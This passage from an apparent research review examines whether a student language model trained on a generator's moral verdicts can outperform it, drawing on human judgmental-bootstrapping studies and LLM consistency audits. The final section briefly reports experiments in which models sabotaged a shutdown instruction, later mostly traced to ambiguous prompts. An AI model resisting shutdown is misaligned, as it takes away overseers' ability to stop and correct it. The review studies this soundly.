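| Six in each of five groups | 70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 50 |
| All ten cases in three groups | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70 |

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for squared error and students that learn linearly from their labels. In the main case, the student's predictions are the closest fit to the labels among the functions it can represent, and

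student's error = floor + transmitted error

The floor is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The transmitted error is the part of the generator's error that the student can represent, and the rest disappears. In the table, the student can represent an error common to a whole group, but not variation within one. The floor is zero there because the reference never varies within a group. One justified exception, like the raffle money, would give its group a floor of 0.09, since a student trained on perfect labels would still score all ten cases at 0.9.

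In one of the paper's examples, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The paper shows that if the student can represent enough directions and also misses enough of them, the supervisors' errors and all the correlations among them are compatible with any student error between the floor and the floor plus the supervisors' error. Ranking generators by accuracy can therefore pick the wrong one.

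Another difficulty, which affects all theorems about squared error, is that a student can have lower squared error than its generator and still give worse verdicts. In the middle row of the table, the student's squared error is 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the generator, but it gets only 50 verdicts right, compared with 70. The student is closer to the reference on the 30 cases that the generator got wrong, but it is still below one half on them, and it has dropped below one half on 20 cases that the generator got right.

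In the table, the student improves more on its generator when the two disagree more. The fall in squared error is 0.21, 0.12 and 0, and each figure equals the average squared disagreement between the two models. Li and Cai credit this identity to Charikar and colleagues. It holds if the student is the closest fit to the labels and can represent the reference exactly, but nobody can check the second condition from the generator's labels.

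Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, split the disagreement into parts, for scores that the two models give to a set of responses:

disagreement = (difference in average score)² + student's variance + generator's variance − 2 × covariance

The covariance is large when the two models' scores rise and fall together, which may only mean that they make the same mistakes. If a generator scores four pieces of advice 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the correct order is the reverse, a student that copies those scores has zero disagreement with the generator and a covariance of 0.05, equal to each model's variance. Osooli and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the student's error, (√generator's error + √disagreement)². This bound is never lower than the generator's error, so it can't be used to show that a student has surpassed its generator. In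 the first row of the table, the bound is 1.01 and the student's actual error is 0.09.

Their bound adds the disagreement, while the inequality of Xu and colleagues subtracts it. Both are valid because disagreement can move the student towards the reference or away from it. A student whose yes-or-no verdicts differ from its generator's majority on ten cases could have ten more correct verdicts than that majority, or ten fewer.

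Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can establish whether training a student on its supervisor's predictions reduces error. They construct two situations with the same cases, the same supervisor predictions and the same students. In both, the supervisor draws a distinction that the student cannot represent. In the first situation the distinction is sound, and the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. In the second the distinction is mistaken, and the student's squared error is 3 lower. In at least one of the two situations, any method that uses no reference labels must be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

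A few reference labels can be enough to show whether there is a gain. Li and Cai's formula for the gain uses the reference only in an average, where it is multiplied by the difference between the generator's prediction and the student's. Cases where the two predictions agree contribute nothing to that average, so only cases where they differ are informative. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. The results assume squared error and a linear learner, and the experiments behind them use synthetic data.

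### What the student knew before fine-tuning

A student can correct a shared error if it did not depend on the generator for that judgment. In one of Moniri and Hassani's two models of this, pretraining has left the student with a direction in which its weights can grow more freely, and that direction has a correlation ζ with the truth. The student's error minus the generator's then equals what it would be without pretraining, minus ζ² times a nonnegative quantity. In their simulations, a student with a larger ζ could beat a generator that had the best possible penalty, but a student with a small ζ never did.

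Their other model involves two skills, one easy to learn but specific to the task and one hard to learn but useful across many tasks. For conversation in an unfamiliar language, these would be vocabulary and logical reasoning. The generator, trained briefly from scratch, learns only the easy skill. The student already has the hard skill from pretraining and learns the easy one in a single training step on the generator's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's weights then align with both skills. They do not prove how much its error falls, and they warn that too much training on the generator's labels can make the student forget the hard skill.

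In a moral setting, a generator might apply a hospital's rules on consent correctly but miss that a patient signed only because her son was standing over her, which would be a shared error. A student whose pretraining taught it to recognise pressure could learn the rules from the generator's verdicts and still judge the pressured patients correctly. It would beat the generator's majority verdict on those cases, but its better judgment would come from pretraining, because the generator's labels on those cases would be wrong.

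The obvious check is how the student judged pressured patients before fine-tuning. If it already judged them correctly, it learned nothing about pressure from the generator. If it did not, the result is harder to interpret, because a student may have an ability that it rarely uses. For example, it might have discussed the son's presence at length without giving a verdict. Fine-tuning on short, decisive answers could then improve its verdicts by bringing out a judgment that the generator never had.

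### Teaching from the student's errors

Another way to correct shared error is to change what the student learns from. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) propose using the generator's learning method to estimate the student's mistakes, instead of training the student to match the generator's outputs. This approach needs some cases with labels from an outside source, which in a moral setting would be reference verdicts.

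Each round begins by comparing the student's predictions with the labels on those cases to get the student's errors, or residuals. The generator's method then fits the residuals and predicts the student's errors on the cases of interest, which have no labels. The student shifts its predictions to cancel the predicted errors and refits. The rounds end when the predicted errors no longer change the student.

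Suppose a generator's method always recovers half of whatever it tries to learn. If the truth is 1, the generator outputs 0.5, and a student that matches it stays at 0.5. If the student instead learns from the method's estimates of its own error, it starts at 0 with an error of −1, which the method estimates as −0.5, so the student moves to 0.5. The method then estimates the remaining error of −0.5 as −0.25, and the student moves to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. This works because the same bias applies in every round, but only to what the student still gets wrong.

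Yamamoto and Wainwright compare the two procedures for kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of curve fitting. They prove that when the generator has a fixed bias, a student that matches it keeps an error above some constant, no matter how many labelled cases are available. They also prove that with the residual method, the error shrinks at the best rate any method could achieve, even if the labelled cases differ in kind from the cases of interest. Their experiments use synthetic regression problems and image classification.

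The method can correct only errors that the generator's learner can detect. If that learner cannot represent who is telling the story, it will estimate no error in a student that sides with the narrator, and the student will keep doing so. When the method works, the better judgment comes from the reference verdicts. If the generator's own verdicts replaced them, the residuals would measure only the student's distance from the generator, and each round would bring the student closer to the generator's mistakes.

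## Models of human judges that beat the judges

The oldest evidence that a student can beat its generator comes from regression models of human experts. In the 1960s psychologists began fitting simple formulas to experts' judgments, and they found that the formula often predicted outcomes better than the expert did. They call this method judgmental bootstrapping, and it is unrelated to the resampling technique statisticians call bootstrapping.

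Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. All the patients already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against it.

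For each psychologist he fitted an equation

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

where the x's are a patient's scores and the b's are the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The diagnoses played no part in the fitting. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless, and the typical equation's predictions at 0.31. Of the 29 equations, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Most of them also won on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the equations to about 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, 79% beat their psychologists, and with only 86 patients to learn from, 72% did.

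### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with a formula psychologists had developed from Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person sees an outcome only through a set of cues (here, the 11 test scores).

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It depends on the task and not on the judge.
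- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the equation fitted to them. It is high if the judge applies one linear policy consistently.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two equations, the one fitted to the outcome and the one fitted to the judge. It measures the quality of the judge's policy.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge's departures from the policy tend to be in the right direction, for instance because the judge notices a telling combination of scores.

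Replacing the judge with the fitted equation sets Rₛ to 1, because the equation predicts its own outputs perfectly. This makes the last square root zero, so the C term disappears. G and Rₑ don't change, so the equation's accuracy is G·Rₑ.

Suppose two doctors predict patients' recovery from the same cues, with Rₑ = 0.8 and C = 0. One applies a good policy erratically, and the other applies a poor policy consistently.

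| Doctor | G | Rₛ | Doctor's accuracy | Equation's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy, erratic | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Poor policy, steady | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The two doctors are equally accurate, but an equation fitted to the first doctor's judgments is far more accurate than one fitted to the second's, because the equation removes inconsistency without changing the policy the doctor follows.

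Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and fitted an equation to the averages.

| Judge | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Judge's accuracy | Equation's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

For the typical psychologist, inconsistency lowered accuracy by about 0.07 and useful departures from the linear policy raised it by about 0.045, so the equation was slightly more accurate than the psychologist. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments had already removed most of the inconsistency. The average's remaining departures from the linear policy were more useful than noisy, so the equation lost accuracy by discarding them.

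The second row is the closest that Goldberg's study comes to a K-sample vote, but averaging 29 people also cancels their individual habits, which averaging one language model's repeated answers cannot do. A better test would compare each equation with the average of many ratings by the same psychologist, but Goldberg's psychologists did not rate the patients repeatedly. If a person's ratings of the same cases on two occasions correlate at ρ, averaging many such ratings multiplies accuracy by 1/√ρ. The typical psychologist's average would therefore match the equation's accuracy at ρ = 0.82 and exceed it at any lower value. Goldberg remarks that equations of this kind generally predict a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeat ratings do. Taken literally, that puts ρ near 0.77 and the averaged psychologist's accuracy at 0.32, against 0.31 for the equation. On this rough estimate,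 averaging many ratings from the same psychologist would have improved accuracy at least as much as the equations did.

Rₛ is also an imperfect measure of consistency. A psychologist who consistently followed a complicated rule would still have an Rₛ below 1, and the equation would remove the complications along with any noise. If some of those complications were mistakes, the equation would also correct stable errors, much as pooling smooths out isolated errors. Only repeated ratings could separate the noise from the stable complications.

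### Random weights

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) quotes and retracts his claim from the year before that the equation distils the expert's wisdom and discards the effects of boredom and headaches, adding, "I was wrong." He had wondered whether any sensible linear equation would beat the judges, regardless of whose weights it used. To find out, he had an assistant put every cue on a common scale, give each weight the sign expected to predict the outcome, and draw its size at random. They built 10,000 such equations for each of several prediction tasks.

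*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the average correlations with the outcome for five tasks. In the ellipse task, people learned to estimate values that experimenters had used a formula to assign to drawings, based on their size, shape and greyness.

| Prediction | Judge | Equation fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
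| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges in four tasks and tied in the fifth. They did better than the equations fitted to the judges in three, although the 1972 paper claims more. Equal weights did best in every task. They mathematically outperform the average random equation because adding up many random equations gives roughly equal weights, and a sum of predictors that each correlate positively with the outcome correlates with it better than its parts do on average.

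The sizes of the weights matter so little because different weightings of the same cues give similar predictions. If two cues x and y are unrelated, x + 2y and 2x + y still correlate at 0.80, and the correlation is higher if the cues are positively related. A judge who knows which way each cue points will therefore have a policy close to the best one, but so will a model that uses random weights with the correct signs.

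Dawes concluded that people's contribution is to choose the cues and know their direction. One of his examples is a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did.

A judge's weights can still carry expertise. The best of Goldberg's 29 equations reached 0.43, well above equal weights at 0.34 and near the 0.46 of the best possible linear equation. But Goldberg needed the diagnoses to identify the psychologist behind that equation, because neither Rₛ nor agreement with the group average was a dependable guide to the best judge. The same problem arises in choosing a generator by how steady its verdicts are.

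### How large the gain usually is

The lens model equation gives the condition under which the fitted equation wins:

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

With the typical psychologist's values, C would have to exceed about 0.13 for the judge to beat the model. It was 0.08, so the model won. For the average of the 29, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and C was 0.13, so the averaged judgment beat its model. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, connected this kind of condition to data from many studies and concluded that a fitted equation improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". He inferred that people could use the method blindly when outcomes are missing. He did not establish when the fitted equation would beat equal weights.

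*Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the averages for G, Rₛ, Rₑ and C were 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.05. The fitted equations' average accuracy was 0.64, a gain of 0.09. The gain was larger when judges were less consistent or less experienced, and when researchers gave them the cues instead of leaving them to work out the cues themselves. The 0.64 probably overstates the equations' accuracy. It was calculated as G·Rₑ, not measured on new cases, and where an experimental paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which removes the judge's only advantage over the equations.

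A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found a similar gain in a narrower set of studies. It left out every study in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, because feedback is rare in real work. Across the remaining 52 tasks, the average gain was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), with 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts. The paper reports a positive gain in 42 tasks, but the gains it lists, to two decimals, are positive in 35, zero in six and negative in 11.

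### Where the equation did not help

Four of the zeros come from weather forecasts by experts and students, where the judges were probably so consistent that there was little noise to remove. Other failures came from how the equations were fitted. Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which firms would go bankrupt within three years. According to Dawes, the officers got 74% right on average, and the equations fitted to their judgments got 72%. Libby found that 77% of the officers beat their equations, but many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the equations to the same judgments, 72% of the equations beat their officers.

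Fitting a model to too few cases can also erase most of the gain. In the hospital sample where Goldberg's psychologists were most accurate, all 29 equations beat the psychologists they modeled when he fitted and tested them on the same 200 patients. When he fitted the 11 weights to 33 patients and tested on the rest, 62% of the equations beat their psychologists, and the average gain fell from 0.05 to 0.01.

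Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) reviewed eleven comparisons and found eight gains, two ties and one loss. The loss came from a study of 26,197 Israeli conscripts. Interviewers rated each man's traits and his overall chance of success, and the researchers compared the overall ratings with disciplinary offences over the next three years. The interviewers' accuracy was 0.230, and that of the equations modelling them was 0.216. Armstrong's explanation is that the interviewers counted independence in a man's favour, though it has no obvious bearing on discipline, and the equations applied this wrong rule consistently. This explanation is incomplete because the interviewers used the same rule, and by the lens model equation a poor policy shrinks the gain without turning it into a loss, as long as G is positive. For the equations to do worse, the interviewers' departures from their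 own policy must have been informative. Perhaps they noticed something in the interviews that the trait ratings missed.

Armstrong's oldest example is more worrying for distillation. In 1917 Hughes reported that experts who rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop agreed substantially with one another. An equation fitted to a typical expert matched the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on ear length. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so it is unknown whether the equation beat them, but it did reproduce their shared error. Cronbach and Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that if judges share a misconception about a cue, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

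### What carries over to language models

The lens model equation suggests that a student that only applies its generator's policy more consistently should gain most from a noisy generator with good judgment and least from a steady one with poor judgment. But these studies measured success by correlation with an outcome, which ignores constant bias, while the error equation includes it. Shifting all of a psychologist's ratings two steps towards psychosis would leave the correlation unchanged. A generator that is too quick to blame people in every kind of case has this kind of error, and the human studies cannot show whether imitation reduces it.

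These studies also had outcomes to check against, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a bankruptcy. Moral verdicts usually have only other people's judgments. Kaufmann and Wittmann found four tasks where the standard was somebody's opinion, and the models' average gain over the judges in those tasks was 0.03, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25. In one, general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, the standard was an expert on the guidelines, and the models did worse than the doctors by 0.05. Four tasks are too few to conclude that such models fail against this kind of standard, but the studies of human judges give little evidence that they succeed.

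The biggest difference is that a fitted equation uses only the cues people chose for it, while a language model reads the whole case and draws on its pretraining. A language model that beats its generator might therefore have a better policy, which an equation fitted to a psychologist could not have, because the equation's G is the judge's G by definition.

Dawes's random weights suggest a control for such a claim. Developers could train a second copy of the student on verdicts from a much cruder source, such as a short rule that condemns lying, theft and injury and permits everything else. If that copy did as well as the original, the original would have learned little from the generator's verdicts beyond whether each obvious consideration counts for or against an act.

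## Asking the same case again: audits of moral verdicts

Goldberg's psychologists rated each patient once, so he could not measure their noise directly. A language model can judge the same case repeatedly, and several research groups have used this to measure how much moral verdicts vary when only the random draw changes. The amount of this variation limits how much a student can gain from averaging away its generator's noise.

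### How often a verdict changes by itself

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models to judge each of 2,939 Reddit dilemmas three times, at a temperature of 0.4. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody, or decline to judge for lack of information. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict between runs on 3.9% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 6.2%, Qwen2.5-72B on 9.8% and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4%.

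These self-disagreement rates overstate the noise in a single answer, because two of the three answers usually still agree. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts on some case and departs from its modal verdict with probability v. Its three answers then fail to match with probability

1 − (1 − v)³ − v³ = 3v(1 − v)

Since v is at most one half, this is at least 1.5v. Averaged over the cases, the chance that an answer differs from the modal verdict is therefore at most two thirds of the self-disagreement rate, or 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek V3. This limit can be a little higher if a model gives more than two different verdicts on a case, but it can never exceed the self-disagreement rate.

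The rate at which GPT-4.1 departs from its modal verdicts limits how much a student can gain from noise reduction. Taking the modal verdict every time cannot add more correct verdicts than there were departures, and it adds fewer if some of the departures were correct. If a student beat GPT-4.1's single answers by eight points on cases like these, noise reduction could account for at most 2.6 of the eight. The student would have to differ from GPT-4.1's modal verdicts to gain the rest. A two-point gain could come entirely, partly or not at all from noise reduction.

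The ceiling applies only to the settings that produced it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's standard prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the temperature acts almost directly on the verdict. If an answer differs from the most common verdict 5% of the time at a temperature of 0.4, the temperature rule implies that it will do so about 24% of the time at a temperature of 1. A developer who samples training labels at 1 but estimates the noise at 0.4 would conclude that most of a student's gain must come from correcting systematic error, when noise reduction could explain all of it.

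Newer models seem to be at least as steady when choosing between only two verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each at two reasoning settings. Within each of the ten configurations, the yes-or-no verdict varied on 0 to 7 scenarios, so noise could account for less than five points of any gain. Three of the five models ran at a temperature of zero, which should have removed the variation, so the figures mix two kinds of measurement. Madur also asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its verdict, and that label varied on 4 to 22 scenarios. A student that learns from written justifications may therefore inherit more noise in its reasons than in its verdicts.

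Ratings on a scale vary more. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has smoked, drunk heavily, taken drugs or eaten badly. They asked 12 models in 19 configurations how far that patient was responsible, with ten separate sessions per condition at a temperature of 1. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of its answers. The lower figure is about what fair coin tosses between two neighbouring ratings would produce, because one of the two usually comes out ahead in ten tosses and accounts for about 62% of them on average. But a move from "agree" to "somewhat agree" barely changes the moral verdict.

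The same models answered much more consistently when deciding who should get the kidney. Most configurations chose "decide randomly" in nearly every response, while 67.6% of the people in the original human study gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful habit. If the majority of those people is the reference, most of the models make a stable error that repeating the question would not remove, but if the reference is equal treatment, the models are right and that majority is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues don't choose between these references, and the models' consistency is not evidence for either.

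### Which cases vary

Noise is concentrated in contested cases, as Scherrer and colleagues found in the 2023 survey that produced the MoralChoice scenarios. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), they asked 28 models to choose between two actions in about 1,400 situations, using three phrasings and both orders of the options. On clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models reliably chose the action that human annotators preferred. On ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life, most models chose each option about half the time.

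Four large proprietary models were exceptions in having firm preferences on ambiguous cases, and they largely agreed with each other, which Shi and Scherrer tentatively attribute to training on human preferences. There was also an exception among the clear cases. When a basketball player could fake a foul to win a free throw, 11 of the 28 models preferred to fake it. Shi and Scherrer speculate that such minor cheating is common in the text the models learned from. If so, a student with similar pretraining might well make the same mistake even without learning it from its generator's labels.

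Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the unevenness with 15 answers per model on 200 cases. They computed the normalised entropy of each set of answers,

−(1 / log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that give verdict k. It is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they spread evenly over the five verdicts. One dissenting answer in 15 gives about 0.15. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 0.157, so DeepSeek's average is about what one dissent on every case would produce.

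When a model's entropy was higher, its verdict was more likely to flip after the researchers altered the story. The correlation across the models is 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract but 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section, so its strength is unclear, though its direction is not. The overall noise ceiling may therefore be far too low for a test set of hard cases and too high for one of easy cases, so developers have to estimate the ceiling from the test cases themselves.

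### Noise compared with other changes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the stories. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash make trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather, and rewrite the dilemmas from another point of view. They compared one verdict on each altered story with the majority of three verdicts on the original. The table includes the ceiling on noise derived above. If the model wavers between two verdicts, that ceiling is the highest flip rate that noise alone would produce in this comparison too.

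| Model | Self-disagreement over three runs | Most that noise can explain | Flips after a trivial edit | Flips after a new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of trivial edits, 7.5% on average, lies largely within the models' self-disagreement. That may be right for DeepSeek V3, but it is wrong for GPT-4.1 and Claude, whose flip rates are higher than even their full self-disagreement rates. Something besides the random draw must have moved some of their verdicts. Some edits may not have been trivial. Two reviewers checked 100 altered dilemmas and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but 6% failed at least one other check, for example because the tone had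 shifted.

The effect of a new point of view is far too large to be noise for any of the four models.

Changing the instructions altered many verdicts too. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed, and when they moved the same instructions into the system message, 22.5% did. When they gave the model only the story and let it reply freely, 55.0% changed. They describe these choices as the dominant source of instability, but the comparison favours that conclusion in two ways. First, the sample for these tests had equal numbers of cases from each of four verdict types, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blame the other party. Verdicts of that type flipped only 8.9% of the time when the story changed, compared with about half for verdicts that blame everyone or nobody, so the sample has a much larger share of fragile cases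 than the full set. Second, to score the free replies, another model had to translate advice into a verdict, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Even so, rearranging the instructions changes about 20% of verdicts, which is large compared with the noise. If a developer asks for the explanation first when collecting training labels but the verdict first when testing the generator, the generator's own verdicts may differ from the labels on about a fifth of the cases. A student that had copied the labels would then appear to disagree with its generator.

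### Errors that come back every time

These audits measure how consistent a model's verdicts are, but not whether they are right. On tasks with known answers, many of a model's errors are consistent too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for "self-consistent errors" in answers to trivia and school-level science questions. For each answer that a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

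Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The self-consistent count probably misses many stable errors, because it includes only those the model repeats in all 15 samples. A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten will repeat it in all 15 samples only about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The other four fifths of such errors would count as inconsistent, even though a majority vote would almost never correct them.

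Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect from a model's outputs. One common detector, semantic entropy, measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Tan and colleagues scored it by the probability that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is chance level. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A developer who filters training labels by how well the generator agrees with itself will therefore keep the errors that a student cannot average out.

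A second model can help, because errors tend to differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added evidence from a second model's internal states, detection of Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87 in one test. The low overlap may not carry over to moral questions. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, but if there are only two verdicts, two models that are both wrong give the same answer.

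*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows how little voting can achieve when most errors are stable. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a 64-answer vote | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
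|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting helped on average even though it hurt on most questions, because the losses were usually smaller than the gains. If a model is right one time in ten, voting lowers its expected score on that question by only a tenth of a point, but if the right answer leads with 40% of the votes, voting raises the score by six tenths.

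Voting over all 64 answers picks the most common one, so the accuracy figures also give the number of questions where that answer was wrong. For Qwen, this was about 125 of the 198. On 112 of these, at least one sample was right, so voting lowered accuracy, while on the remaining dozen or so every sample was wrong, so voting could not lower it. Overall, voting removed about 4% of Qwen's errors and 6% of Llama's.

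Agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether the leading answer was right. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least, and Bahuguna has no explanation for this. Both models are small and the questions are deliberately hard, so a strong generator judging ordinary moral cases would surely reach a wrong majority less often.

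### The share of error that is noise

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, combine the two kinds of error in a single number. They split a model's error into squared bias and variance, as in the error equation, and define error-incoherence as

total variance / total error

with both sums taken over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model's errors are always the same and 1 if they are all due to variation. Their main version uses a logarithmic measure of error, but they report similar patterns with squared error and with counted errors.

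Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They sampled at least 30 answers per question on science and general-knowledge tests, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer. This was partly because such questions are harder, but among answers to the same question, the half with longer reasoning was also more incoherent and about as accurate. In a family of Qwen models, incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, although the rise was noisy. Averaging several answers lowered incoherence. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

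The findings of Hägele and colleagues conflict less with those of Tan and colleagues than they first appear to. The counts by Tan and colleagues imply that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Their questions were of the easier kind, on which Hägele and colleagues also found that incoherence falls with size. However, the two groups measure slightly different things. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues put a different random set of worked examples in the prompt for each sample, so their variance includes the effect of the prompt as well as that of the random draw. Noise from the random draw alone would be a smaller share of the error.

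Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that error-incoherence can give results opposite to intuition, and that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on Hägele and colleagues' own data. A model that answers a question correctly eight times in nine has an error-incoherence of 1.000, while a model that answers it wrongly eight times in nine has one of 0.125, although the two are equally consistent. These figures follow if variance is the chance that an answer differs from the most common verdict, which is 1/9 for both models, and is divided by error, which is 1/9 for the first model and 8/9 for the second.

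With the squared split, the result is starker. If a single answer to a yes-or-no case is right with probability q, then

error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / (1 − q) = q

On a single case, then, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy, which is 0.89 for the first model and 0.11 for the second. Over many cases, it is the average accuracy weighted by the number of errors the model makes on each case. The measure is correct in a narrow sense, since all of the first model's errors are random departures from a right majority. But it does not measure how much a model's verdicts vary, and using it to compare a student with its generator can be badly misleading.

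In the 100 cases used earlier to illustrate voting, the generator is right 95% of the time on 50 easy cases, 60% on 30 close ones and 10% on 20 wrong-majority ones. The table uses the squared split to compare the generator with three students.

| Model | Correct single answers | Wrong majorities | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 67.5 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Student with the accuracy of a five-answer vote on every case | 70.6 | 20 | 0.23 |
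| Student that always gives the generator's modal verdict | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Student as noisy as the generator, but right 90% of the time on the 20 cases | 83.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

Error-incoherence falls to 0.23 and to zero in the two students that only stabilise the generator's verdicts. On Hägele and colleagues' interpretation, a score of zero would mean that the student's failures had become entirely systematic. Its remaining errors are all systematic, but it has no systematic error that the generator lacked. The student that corrects all 20 wrong majority verdicts has almost twice the generator's error-incoherence, although its answers vary exactly as much as the generator's.

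Stabilising a model also does not always lower its error-incoherence. On the 80 cases where the majority is right, error-incoherence is 0.66 for the generator and 0.68 for the student with five-answer accuracy, because the steadier student's error fell by a larger proportion than its variance. A developer learns more from measuring separately how often the student departs from its most common verdict and on how many cases that verdict is wrong.

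### Variation that is not error

Variation counts as a flaw under both the noise ceiling and error-incoherence. But Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model might also give different answers to the same question, either because the question is ambiguous and the model interprets it differently across samples, or because the model is indifferent between the options and has to pick one.

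They illustrate ambiguity with an experiment in which models were told both to finish a series of problems and to let themselves be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, but later work found that most of this disappeared once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. As an example of indifference, they cite a study that forced models to choose between saving people from different countries. When other researchers offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose that every time.

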